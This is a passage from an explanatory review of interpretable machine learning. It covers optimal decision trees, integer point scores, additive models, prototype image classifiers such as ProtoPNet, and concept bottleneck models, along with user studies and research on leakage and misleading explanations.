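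*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were more accurate than greedy ones by an average of 1 to 2 percentage points, and by as much as 10 on some datasets. Because the average gain is modest, a developer in a hurry might reasonably settle for the greedy tree, but she can't tell whether her dataset is one of the exceptions without searching for the optimal tree.

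### How large a tree can the search handle?

Finding the best tree is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method grows very quickly with problem size in the worst case. Each added level greatly multiplies the number of possible trees. According to Babbar and colleagues, exact methods can handle shallow trees and tens of features but struggle with hundreds.

Babbar and colleagues found that choosing splits greedily reduces accuracy near the top of a decision tree but has very little effect near the leaves, where only a few splits remain. Their method, SPLIT, searches thoroughly over the splits near the top and chooses the lower ones greedily. It ran more than 100 times faster than exact methods, with a loss in performance that they describe as negligible.

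GOSDT and SPLIT accept only yes-or-no facts. Before the search begins, someone has to turn a person's age into statements such as "under 24", and a poor choice of cut-offs limits every tree the program can find. Including all possible cut-offs would solve this but greatly slow the search. Newer programs choose the cut-offs during the search. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026) reports that one of these, Quant-BnB, is limited to trees three questions deep, and that its successor, ConTree, can find trees four deep on medium-sized datasets.

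With a limit of ten minutes, ConTree can do worse than a greedy program such as C4.5. Kiossou and colleagues compared the two on 16 datasets, using trees up to six questions deep. C4.5 was more accurate on new cases in 11 datasets and ConTree in three. On a dataset of dried bean measurements, C4.5 was right 89.7 per cent of the time and ConTree 58.2 per cent. ConTree optimizes the left side of the tree before it starts on the right, so stopping it early can leave a badly lopsided tree.

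Kiossou and colleagues' alternative starts from a greedy tree and gradually allows more departures from the greedy choices. Given enough time, it will also find the best tree, but the user can stop it at any point and still get a reasonable one. On the beans it reached 90.8 per cent. It beat C4.5 on nine of the 16 datasets, by up to about 6 points, and lost on six, by at most 1.5 points.

The largest trees here come from *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2026). They trained trees eight questions deep on datasets of up to 60 million cases, where the exact methods they compared didn't finish in the time allowed. To test fewer cut-offs, their method uses the fact that moving 50 cases from one branch to the other can change the lowest achievable number of errors by at most 50. So when a cut-off produces 50 more errors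 than the best tree found so far, the program can skip all neighbouring cut-offs that would move 50 cases or fewer.

That argument is exact only if the program also finds the best tree for each branch. To save time, Zou and colleagues estimate the branches of deeper trees greedily, so trees more than two questions deep are not guaranteed to be optimal. They compared their depth-three trees with the true optimum on 42 small datasets and found an average gap in training accuracy of 0.58 per cent. The gap at depth eight is unknown. A tree of that depth can contain 255 questions, although each decision uses only eight.

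### Point scores

A point score gives whole-number points for a few facts, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. Imagine that a hospital wants to estimate the risk that a patient will return within a month of going home. It gives 2 points for another hospital stay in the past six months, and 1 point each for being over 75, taking ten or more medicines and living alone. The risk is

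probability = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − score))

An 80-year-old who takes twelve medicines and lives with her daughter scores 2 points, which gives a risk of about 27 per cent. If she had also been in hospital in the spring, she would score 4 points and the risk would be about 73 per cent. Nobody at the bedside has to calculate an exponential, because the hospital can print the results:

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
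|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The increase in risk depends on the patient's risk before the point is added, so the first point adds 7 percentage points and the third adds 23.

Doctors use a point score called 2HELPS2B, a mnemonic for its items, to estimate the chance that a hospital patient will have a seizure. Aaron Struck, Berk Ustun and colleagues published it in 2017. A patient gets 1 point for a past seizure and 1 point for each of four patterns in a recording of the brain's electrical activity, such as isolated spikes of the kind associated with epilepsy. Brief bursts of rhythmic activity count for 2 points. The totals correspond to the same risks as in the table above, so a patient with a past seizure and isolated spikes scores 2 points and has a risk of about 27 per cent. Checking that sum takes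 a few seconds, but recognising the patterns takes training, and someone who only redid the addition would not notice that the spikes had been misread.

Struck and colleagues chose the items and points with RiskSLIM, a program by Ustun and Rudin that searches directly among scores with small whole-number points. A developer could instead fit an ordinary weighted sum and round its weights, but rounding can distort the score badly. Weights of 1.4, 0.6 and 0.4 would become 1, 1 and 0, so the second fact would count as much as the first and the third would not count at all.

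RiskSLIM also minimises a loss plus a penalty, but the penalty applies to each item in the score. The loss depends on the probability that the score gave to what happened. If a patient returns to hospital, a forecast of 27 per cent adds −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, to the loss, while a forecast of 73 per cent adds only about 0.31. So, unlike in CORELS and GOSDT, a penalty of 0.01 can't be read as 1 per cent of cases.

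Branch-and-bound search works here because the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the points. A flat surface that touches the bowl at one place lies below it everywhere else, so it gives an underestimate of the loss that is quick to compute. RiskSLIM can use these underestimates to show, for example, that every score that gives 3 to 5 points for age is worse than the best one found so far, and discard them all at once.

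### Generalized additive models

A fact in a point score either earns its points or doesn't, so a patient of 76 counts the same as one of 95. A generalized additive model replaces the points with curves. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, give the standard equation:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of yes. The function g converts that probability to a scale on which contributions can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds. β₀ is a fixed starting value, and each f is a curve showing how much one feature adds or subtracts at each of its values.

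Suppose the starting value is −2.0. The age curve adds 0.7 for a patient of 82, the medicines curve adds 0.4 for twelve medicines, and the earlier hospital stay adds 1.1. The total is 0.2, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)) is about 55 per cent.

The explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft researchers developed, is a modern model of this type. It also includes terms for selected pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

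Training starts with rough predictions and goes through the features in turn. For each one, the procedure fits a small tree, using that feature alone, to the remaining errors. After many rounds, it adds up all the small trees for age to get the age curve, and does the same for every other feature. It then finds pairs of features that matter in combination and learns a grid of values for each pair, and averages the results of several models trained on different samples of the data. To make a prediction, the finished model looks up one value for each feature and each pair, and adds them.

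Because the model only adds, a person can read one curve without knowing the others. Going from age 70 to 80 changes the total by the same amount whatever medicines the patient takes, unless age also appears in a pair. A doctor could see a mistake like the pneumonia model's as a negative value for asthma. But a model with 30 features and ten pairs requires 40 look-ups and a long sum of decimals for every prediction, which few people could do in their heads. In Lipton's terms, such a model is decomposable but rarely simulatable.

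A curve accurately describes what the model does with one feature, but an effect can be split across related features. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained explainable boosting machines to predict high incomes from census records. They then chose new training settings that penalised any gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, with almost no change in overall performance. They concluded that the model relied less on sex. That is true of the feature named "sex", but the records also have a field whose values include "husband" and "wife". A reader would have to check that field's curve too before concluding that the model treated men and women alike.

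### What happens when people run the models

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could run three kinds of model by hand. They recruited 1,000 online participants with at least a high-school education and analysed the answers of 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort. Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a very small neural network. The models used two to five features with no real-world meaning, so nobody could guess an answer from general knowledge.

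Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other models, they filled in a worksheet that led them through each multiplication and addition, with one page for each layer of the network. After working out the output for one input, they had to say what it would be if one number changed slightly, without blanks for a new calculation. Someone guessing would have been right half the time on either task.

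| Model | Ran it correctly | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The participants did clearly better with trees than with logistic regression or the network. Logistic regression had no reliable advantage over the network when participants filled in the worksheet, but it did when they had to judge the effect of a change. On that task, their answers for the network were no better than guessing. Some participants spent more than 30 minutes running a network.

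These scores are low for models that people usually consider easy to follow. If everyone who failed to follow the tree guessed, and half guessed correctly, only about 54 per cent followed it. The same calculation gives about 27 per cent for logistic regression. The worksheets may partly explain the low scores, since they involved negative decimals and a final step with an exponent. A point score with whole numbers and a printed table would have spared people most of that arithmetic, but Slack and colleagues didn't test one.

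They also counted the elementary operations needed for each answer. In one tree, an input that reached its leaf at the fifth level took 17 operations, and one that reached the tenth took 32. People took longer as the count rose. With trees they also made more mistakes, but accuracy showed no clear trend for the other models. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations. No tree or regression in the study needed that many, so people may have failed as much because of the length of the calculation as because of the type of model.

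Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, used only decision sets, which are unordered collections of rules, and varied what was in them. An earlier study had found that people described the behaviour of decision sets faster and more accurately than that of rule lists, perhaps because they didn't have to remember which rules had already failed.

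The rules described what imaginary aliens liked to eat or which medicines would treat them. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one they were shown, or say whether changing one fact would make a difference. The researchers varied the number of rules from two to ten, the number of newly defined terms from one to five, and how often the relevant facts appeared in the rules.

New terms slowed people down most. Each one added about 6 seconds, so going from the fewest to the most added more than 20 seconds. Each additional rule added about 1 second, or around 10 seconds over the whole range, but this effect was statistically reliable in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same facts made little difference. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring combination of conditions in full each time than when the rules gave it a name, as a lender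 might define "overextended" once and then use the word in several rules. The researchers had expected the names to help.

None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they suspect that people dealt with harder rules by taking longer. They excluded all but 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mostly for failing practice questions, so the results describe people who could already handle this kind of logic. No model had more than ten rules, so the study can't show when extra time stops being enough.

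Raising the penalty on rules or leaves until accuracy begins to fall may not produce the model that is easiest to use. Babbar and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people found trees with fewer leaves more interpretable, but preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves. A program that limits depth would favor the trees those people liked less. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) compared measures such as the number of questions in a tree and the average path length, and found that the best model by one measure could rank far down the list by another.

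The same paper mentions a case, reported by Nada Lavrač, in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. A short tree may leave out a symptom that any doctor would ask about, and so look carelessly made even if the symptom adds nothing to the prediction. Hase and Bansal's ratings showed that preference is weak evidence of understanding, but a doctor who thinks a tree leaves out something important may not follow it.

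## How do prototype models decide by comparison, and is the likeness they show the one they use?

Rule lists, trees and point scores use facts that already have names, such as age or prior offences, but a photograph has only pixels. Prototype models compare parts of a new picture with learned reference cases, called prototypes, and base the answer on how closely the parts match. A birdwatcher would probably explain how she recognised a clay-colored sparrow in a similar way, by pointing to its head and saying that it looks like others she has seen. Nobody can redo the model's comparisons by hand, but a person can look at each matched pair and judge whether the two pictures are alike. This judgement checks the model's reasoning only if the model matched them because of the likeness the person sees.

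### How ProtoPNet scores a picture

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which most later prototype models build on. The team, which included Rudin, tested it mainly on a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

ProtoPNet starts with a convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small filters all over a picture. The network turns a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 7-by-7 grid of cells. Each cell holds a feature vector, a list of at least 128 numbers that roughly describes what is in that part of the picture. Each cell corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square, but its numbers can also depend on pixels outside the square.

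A prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten for each species, or 2,000 in all. For each prototype, the model calculates the squared distance d² to all 49 cells, by subtracting the two lists entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up. It keeps the smallest distance and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, the formula gives these values:

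| Squared distance | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 9.2 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The similarity falls steeply at first as distance grows, so a close match counts for much more than a distant one. One exact match counts for more than thirteen matches at a squared distance of 1.

Finally, the model multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, it matched the bird's head to a head prototype of that species with a similarity of 6.5, and the wing to a wing prototype with a similarity of 4.4. If both weights were 1, these matches would add 10.9 to the woodpecker's score. The model predicts the species with the highest score. This last step computes a point score, so a person can recompute it once she has the similarities.

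Because the model keeps only the best match for each prototype, it can't count how often a part appears. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers on such models, lists this among the models' limits and adds that they don't capture how the detected parts relate to one another.

### How training attaches a picture to each prototype

Training has three stages. In the first, the procedure adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together. It holds the final weights fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. The quantity to minimise is

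loss = classification loss + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any cell of a training picture and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over all the pictures. The separation cost is the negative of the same average for prototypes of the wrong species. Lowering the loss therefore pulls parts of a woodpecker picture towards woodpecker prototypes and pushes them away from those of other species.

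After this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to anything in a real picture. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest feature vector from a training picture of the same species, so the developer can show where the prototype came from. Chen and colleagues prove that projection won't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the winning species was far enough ahead.

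The third stage adjusts only the final weights, with a penalty that pushes negative weights towards zero. This is meant to avoid reasons such as "it is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a jay".

To display a match, the program enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest similarity. The rectangle is an estimate, made after the decision, of which pixels the feature vector describes, and the model doesn't use it to decide.

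The table compares ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped bird photographs with that of the same networks without a prototype layer. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Opaque version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

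ProtoPNet did better with the two VGG networks and worse with the other four, by at most 3.5 points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, close to the 85.1 per cent of a strong opaque model, but anyone checking a species' score would then have to look at thirty prototypes.

### Trees, shared prototypes and vision transformers

Many of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes are near-duplicates, partly because species that share a feature each need their own copy of it. Several later designs reduce the number. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes after training, while ProtoPool learns during training which classes should share a prototype. ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the grid from its highest, so a prototype that matches every part of the picture moderately well, as a patch of plain sky might, scores low.

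ProtoTree replaces the final sum with a decision tree, in which each question is whether a certain prototype is present in the picture.

PIP-Net stores no reference vectors. For each cell, its network divides a total of 1 among the prototypes, which encourages each cell to belong to just one of them. Training shows the network two altered versions of the same picture, with different colours for instance, and rewards it for assigning matching cells to the same prototype. Its final weights can't be negative, so a picture that matches no prototype should get a score near zero for every class, and the model can then abstain. This safeguard may not be reliable. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) gave bird photographs to PIP-Nets they had trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays, and the models never abstained.

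ProtoViT uses a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network. The transformer cuts the picture into patches and computes a description of each one. A prototype consists of up to four small patches, so it can follow the shape of a beak or a wing better than one rectangle can. But each patch's description can draw on all the other patches in its picture, so two patches can match because of what is elsewhere in their pictures.

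### Similar to the model and similar to a person

All these designs measure similarity between lists of numbers produced by an opaque network. Training rewards the network for lists that separate the classes, but it does not require the distance between two lists to match how alike the patches look to people.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that people can interpret ProtoPNet's comparisons only if the model gives two patches a high similarity score exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested both directions of this condition on bird photographs, using three ProtoPNets with different underlying networks.

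To find patches that only the model would treat as similar, the researchers added noise to correctly classified pictures. No colour value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and people couldn't see the difference. In one picture, ProtoPNet had matched a head prototype with the bird's head. After the change, it matched the same prototype with the bird's stomach, at a higher similarity, and still named the correct species.

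To find patches that looked alike only to a person, the researchers trained new models after heavily compressing the pictures of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, which leaves marks that people barely notice. The models then found strong matches in compressed test pictures of those species, but similarity dropped sharply and accuracy fell when the researchers supplied the uncompressed originals. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression marks, while the explanation still showed a rectangle around part of a bird.

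The noise experiment is less worrying than it looks, because somebody has to design the noise, and opaque networks have the same weakness. A viewer who saw a head matched with a stomach would also know something was wrong. The compression result matters more in practice. A hospital might collect most of its pictures of one disease from a single machine, and a model could learn the faint traces that machine leaves in them. The matched pairs would look sensible, so a doctor would have no reason to object. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They also found that training on altered pictures made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate.

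### What people make of the comparisons

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested how people use such explanations. Their 19 studies, each with 50 online participants, covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that show heat maps. The participants were not bird experts, and the researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2 per cent of the correct predictions and 53.6 per cent of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, they accepted 66.0 per cent of the correct predictions and 62.8 per cent of the wrong ones. Explanations made of matched pictures therefore did little to help people notice errors.

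In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. Participants were right 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree, and 71.2 per cent with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that colours the regions that contributed most to an opaque network's output. All three figures come from pictures the models had classified correctly. Each method also had its own interface, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

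The participants also rated how similar each matched pair looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no statistically reliable relationship, but their p-values are consistent with a comparison of only about ten items, which could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Participants answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple example tree correctly but did no better than chance when judging ProtoTree's predictions, so poor understanding of trees doesn't explain the ProtoTree results. The bird tree has 511 questions and uses up to ten of them to classify any one picture. This overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so in the four-way task the researchers had participants answer only the last two. For ProtoPNet, they left out most of the technical detail and focused on the matched pairs. People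 who saw all the scores and weights might have done better or given up.

These tasks also did not measure whether people could predict the model's output on new inputs. In Hase and Bansal's study, students seemed to predict a model's output for altered inputs better with prototypes, though the inputs were film reviews and census records.

### A bird classifier with car prototypes

A more recent result shows that a prototype's picture need not resemble what the prototype helps to identify. Baniecki and Biecek replaced the prototypes of three ProtoViT bird classifiers with patches from photographs of cars. The classifiers named the right species 84.5, 86.1 and 87.2 per cent of the time with bird prototypes, and 77.8, 83.6 and 85.7 per cent of the time with car prototypes. One classifier matched a bird's eye to a car headlight with a similarity score of 3.23 out of a possible 4, and this match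 was the main basis for its prediction.

This is possible because the final layer receives only similarity scores. The model can classify birds using any set of reference vectors that gives different patterns of scores for different birds, and the sum doesn't use the pictures attached to those vectors. So high accuracy is not evidence that the pictures show what the model responds to.

The result doesn't mean that ordinary prototypes are arbitrary, because Baniecki and Biecek searched for car patches whose vectors were close to the original ones, and some of the pairs share a visible property, such as an orange bird and an orange car. Anyone would notice a car in an explanation about birds, but someone who didn't know the species would probably see nothing odd when the replacements came from bird species outside the collection. With those replacements, the classifiers lost between 1.6 and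 4.8 points.

### More pictures and better outlines

Viewers may not be able to tell from a single patch which feature the model is responding to. If a prototype shows an orange breast, the feature might be the colour, the shape or the texture of the feathers. ProtoConcepts therefore shows several patches for each prototype. If they are all orange but differ in shape, the shared feature is probably colour. Elhadri and colleagues consider this helpful but point out that viewers still have to guess what the patches have in common. Another design, LucidPPN, separates colour from shape and texture within the model, but doesn't separate shape from texture.

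A developer can also test a guess about what a prototype detects by changing a picture's colour and seeing whether the prototype still responds. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds explanations to ProtoPNet's learned prototypes to clarify why the model treats a patch and a prototype as similar. A description of the prototype from a separate AI model is less reliable, because it is another post-hoc explanation and may mention things that the classifier ignores.

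Other researchers have tried to make the rectangles more accurate. ProtoPFaith drops the enlarged 7 by 7 map and uses Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates for a model's output, to calculate how much each pixel contributes to the similarity. Another method hides everything except the highlighted part of a picture during training and penalises the network if the highlighted area then moves. A more accurate outline shows where the model found a match, but it doesn't explain why the two patches matched. For example, a correct rectangle around a bird's head would not show that the model had matched the compression marks inside it.

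Prototypes are better at exposing faults that people can see. In one study of skin lesions, PIP-Net learned a prototype for coloured patches that appeared only in pictures of benign lesions. A doctor who saw that prototype would know at once that it was irrelevant. With a system called ProtoPDebug, she could mark it as a mistake, and further training would suppress it. However, people sometimes reject a strange-looking prototype that carries real information, and the model's accuracy then falls.

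### Measuring the quality of prototypes

Most of the checks so far depend on somebody looking at pictures. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, instead calculated 22 measures for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. One of them tests whether the highlighted rectangle covers what the model uses. The program adds noise everywhere outside the rectangle and compares the prototype's similarity before (s) and after (s′):

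change = |s − s′| / s

If the similarity falls from 5 to 4, the relative change is 0.2, so part of the match depended on something outside the rectangle. Other measures cover whether a prototype consistently matches the same part of the bird and how much its similarity changes with brightness, blur or compression.

The table shows some results for bird photographs. The last column gives the number of prototypes whose similarity was more than a tenth of the highest similarity in the same picture.

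| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active in an average picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

Schlinge and colleagues used their own training setup and expected lower accuracy than in the original papers, so these figures don't show each model's best performance. The number of active prototypes also makes ProtoPNet look harder to check than it is, because about 99.3 per cent of its final weights were practically zero, leaving an average of about 14 terms in each species' score. A person could add those up, although some of the weights were negative despite the penalty.

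Chen and colleagues recommended removing prototypes whose closest matches came from several species, since these usually showed background. When Schlinge and colleagues did this, they removed about 108 prototypes and accuracy fell by about a point, within the variation between runs. But the remaining prototypes covered about as much background as before.

PIP-Net did best on most measures. Its prototypes were the most stable when the researchers altered a picture, and those active in the same picture responded to clearly different parts of it. However, its highlighted areas included more background than ProtoPNet's, so a developer who wanted explanations that stay on the bird might prefer ProtoPNet.

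None of these measures shows whether a person would see the likeness. Kim and Ha (2026) come closer in *Engram Memory Network* by comparing each picture with its prototypes using two programs designed to approximate how similar people find two images. They also train a model on broad categories only, then check whether the prototypes it selects belong to the same narrower category as the picture. For example, a model might be trained to label skin lesions only as "benign" or "malignant", then tested on whether it explains a melanoma by showing other melanomas.

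By these measures, Kim and Ha's model did better on average than earlier models, including ProtoPNet and ProtoViT. Patch matching worked poorly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, where parts of different pictures correspond less closely than they do in bird photographs. Settings that raised their model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 97.4 per cent also made its explanations somewhat worse. Kim and Ha chose the measures themselves, and a program's estimate of how alike two pictures look is a substitute for asking people.

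Elhadri and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on how to judge these explanations, and that tests with experts on real tasks are rare because they are expensive. Of the 53 papers they reviewed, 45 present methods and only three are analyses. They also note that training the same model twice can produce different prototypes. Two hospitals could therefore train the same design on the same scans and give a patient different reasons for the same diagnosis.

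## How does a concept bottleneck work, and does the prediction depend only on the named concepts?

A concept bottleneck model first predicts the values of concepts that people named before training, such as "black wings" or "bone spurs", and then uses those values to make its final prediction. Anyone who thinks the model has got a concept wrong can change its value and see what the model then predicts. With a prototype model, by contrast, a viewer sees two similar patches and has to guess what they have in common.

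### From picture to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that splits a prediction into two steps. A network g turns the input x, such as an X-ray, into a score for each concept, and a function f turns those scores into a label:

concept scores = g(x)

label = f(concept scores)

To build a concept bottleneck model, researchers resize one layer of an ordinary neural network so that it has one unit for each concept, then train each unit to match its concept. Someone has to label the concepts in the training pictures, but not in new ones.

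Training uses two losses. The concept loss, L_C, measures how far the scores are from the true concepts. The label loss, L_Y, measures how far the final prediction is from the true label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and, separately, teaches f to predict the label from the true concepts. In the finished model, f has to work with g's scores instead.
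- Sequential training teaches g in the same way, then trains f on g's scores, including its mistakes.
- Joint training adjusts g and f together to minimise L_Y + λL_C, where the developer chooses λ.

Joint training produces an ordinary opaque network when λ is zero and approaches sequential training when λ is very large. The label loss influences the concept scores only in joint training.

The researchers tested these models on 36,369 knee X-rays and on the bird photographs later used to test ProtoPNet's successors. The knee models predicted arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also use to grade it. The bird models used 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing colours and beak shapes. The knee column gives the root-mean-square error.

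| Model | Knees: error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Opaque network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the knee task, where a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the opaque network trained on all of it. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The bird models got only about 3 per cent of individual concepts wrong, compared with about 9 per cent when the researchers tried to read the same concepts from the opaque bird network's internal numbers.

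### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose a simplified knee model scores narrowing of the joint space and bone spurs from 0 to 3, and computes

severity = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs

For one X-ray, the network scores narrowing as 1 and spurs as 3, so the severity is 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8, which rounds to grade 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a blemish on the image and changes the 3 to 0. The severity falls to 0.6, which rounds to grade 1. She can make this correction without knowing why the network mistook the blemish for a spur.

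Koh and colleagues' bird models also used a weighted sum, but with 112 terms for each species. For knees, f was a small neural network, so a radiologist would need a computer to redo the second step. Her change also shows only how the model responds, not what would happen to a patient if a surgeon removed the spurs.

To simulate such corrections, the researchers replaced the models' scores with the recorded true values. Correcting two concepts reduced the knee error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several of these groups to get a large improvement. Independent models gained the most, presumably because f had trained on true values. These results are optimistic, since the simulated expert never made a mistake.

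In a jointly trained knee model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concept scores with the true concept values slightly increased the error. Correct values should not make the prediction worse if the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

### How a score can carry more than its concept

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain this kind of failure with cats and dogs. Suppose a model has only two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true concepts can't tell them apart. But joint training might produce a network that scores cats at 0.83 for fur and 0.79 for tail, and dogs the other way round. A person would read all four scores as "probably yes", while f could use the difference:

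probability of cat = 1 / (1 + exp(−100 × (fur − tail)))

For a cat, the difference is 0.04 and the probability is 98 per cent. For a dog, the difference is −0.04 and the probability is 2 per cent. This is leakage, as when the lender's network output 0.451 for applicants from one district.

Joint training would favour the hidden code unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, were above about 13. Lowering one score from 0.83 to 0.79 raises the concept loss by about 0.05, but it reduces the label loss from 0.69, the loss for a 50/50 guess, to 0.02.

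If someone correctly changes a dog's fur score from 0.79 to 1, they overwrite the code that f depends on. The difference becomes 1 − 0.83 = 0.17, and the model is almost certain that the dog is a cat.

### Experiments that detect leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee models with one concept at a time. A single true concept predicts the grade poorly, with an error between 0.59 and 0.80 depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with a single concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. The single score carried most of the information that f needed, whichever concept it was named after. Independent models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as predictions from the true concepts.

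Leakage can also happen without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used handwritten digits with all the fours and fives removed. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so both were false for every image. They trained the concept network first, then trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using its scores. The true concepts would have given 50 per cent accuracy, but the scores gave 69 per cent because they varied with how close each digit came to counting as a 4 or a 5. The same could happen in medicine, so a doctor can't conclude that tremors predict Parkinson's disease just because a score named "increased tremors" does.

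Ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal the problem at all. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models that were almost equally accurate. On one set of computer-generated shapes, both models got nearly every concept and label right. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model did as well as those values allow, while the other did 67 points worse.

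They also measure leakage directly. Let I(a; b) be the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and H(y) the total uncertainty about the label y. For a concept c with score ĉ, the concepts-task leakage is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

If the true concept removes 20 per cent of the uncertainty about the label and the score removes 35 per cent, CTL is 0.15. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the damage done by corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

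A low CTL doesn't show that the model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL for four designs, each trained once. It was 0.002 for one design and between 0.05 and 0.11 for the rest. The design with almost no leakage predicted the label from the image, so its concepts had no part in the decision.

### Yes-or-no concepts

An obvious remedy is to give f only a yes or no for each concept. In the example with cats and dogs, f would receive "fur: yes, tail: yes" for both animals and could not distinguish them. Havasi and colleagues compared this design with models that give f the scores. The last column of the table counts a picture only if the model got all 112 concepts right.

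| Bird model | Right species | All concepts right |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Scores, independent training | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Yes or no | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Yes or no, predicted in sequence | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The first row alone doesn't quite prove leakage, although Havasi and colleagues take the combination of poor concepts and good labels as proof. Koh and colleagues' joint model, with the same λ, got about 3 per cent of its concepts wrong, or three or four per bird, and the other 108 might well be enough to identify the species. The corrections are better evidence of leakage, because models trained jointly or sequentially on scores still named wrong species after the researchers had supplied every true concept, while the yes-or-no models improved.

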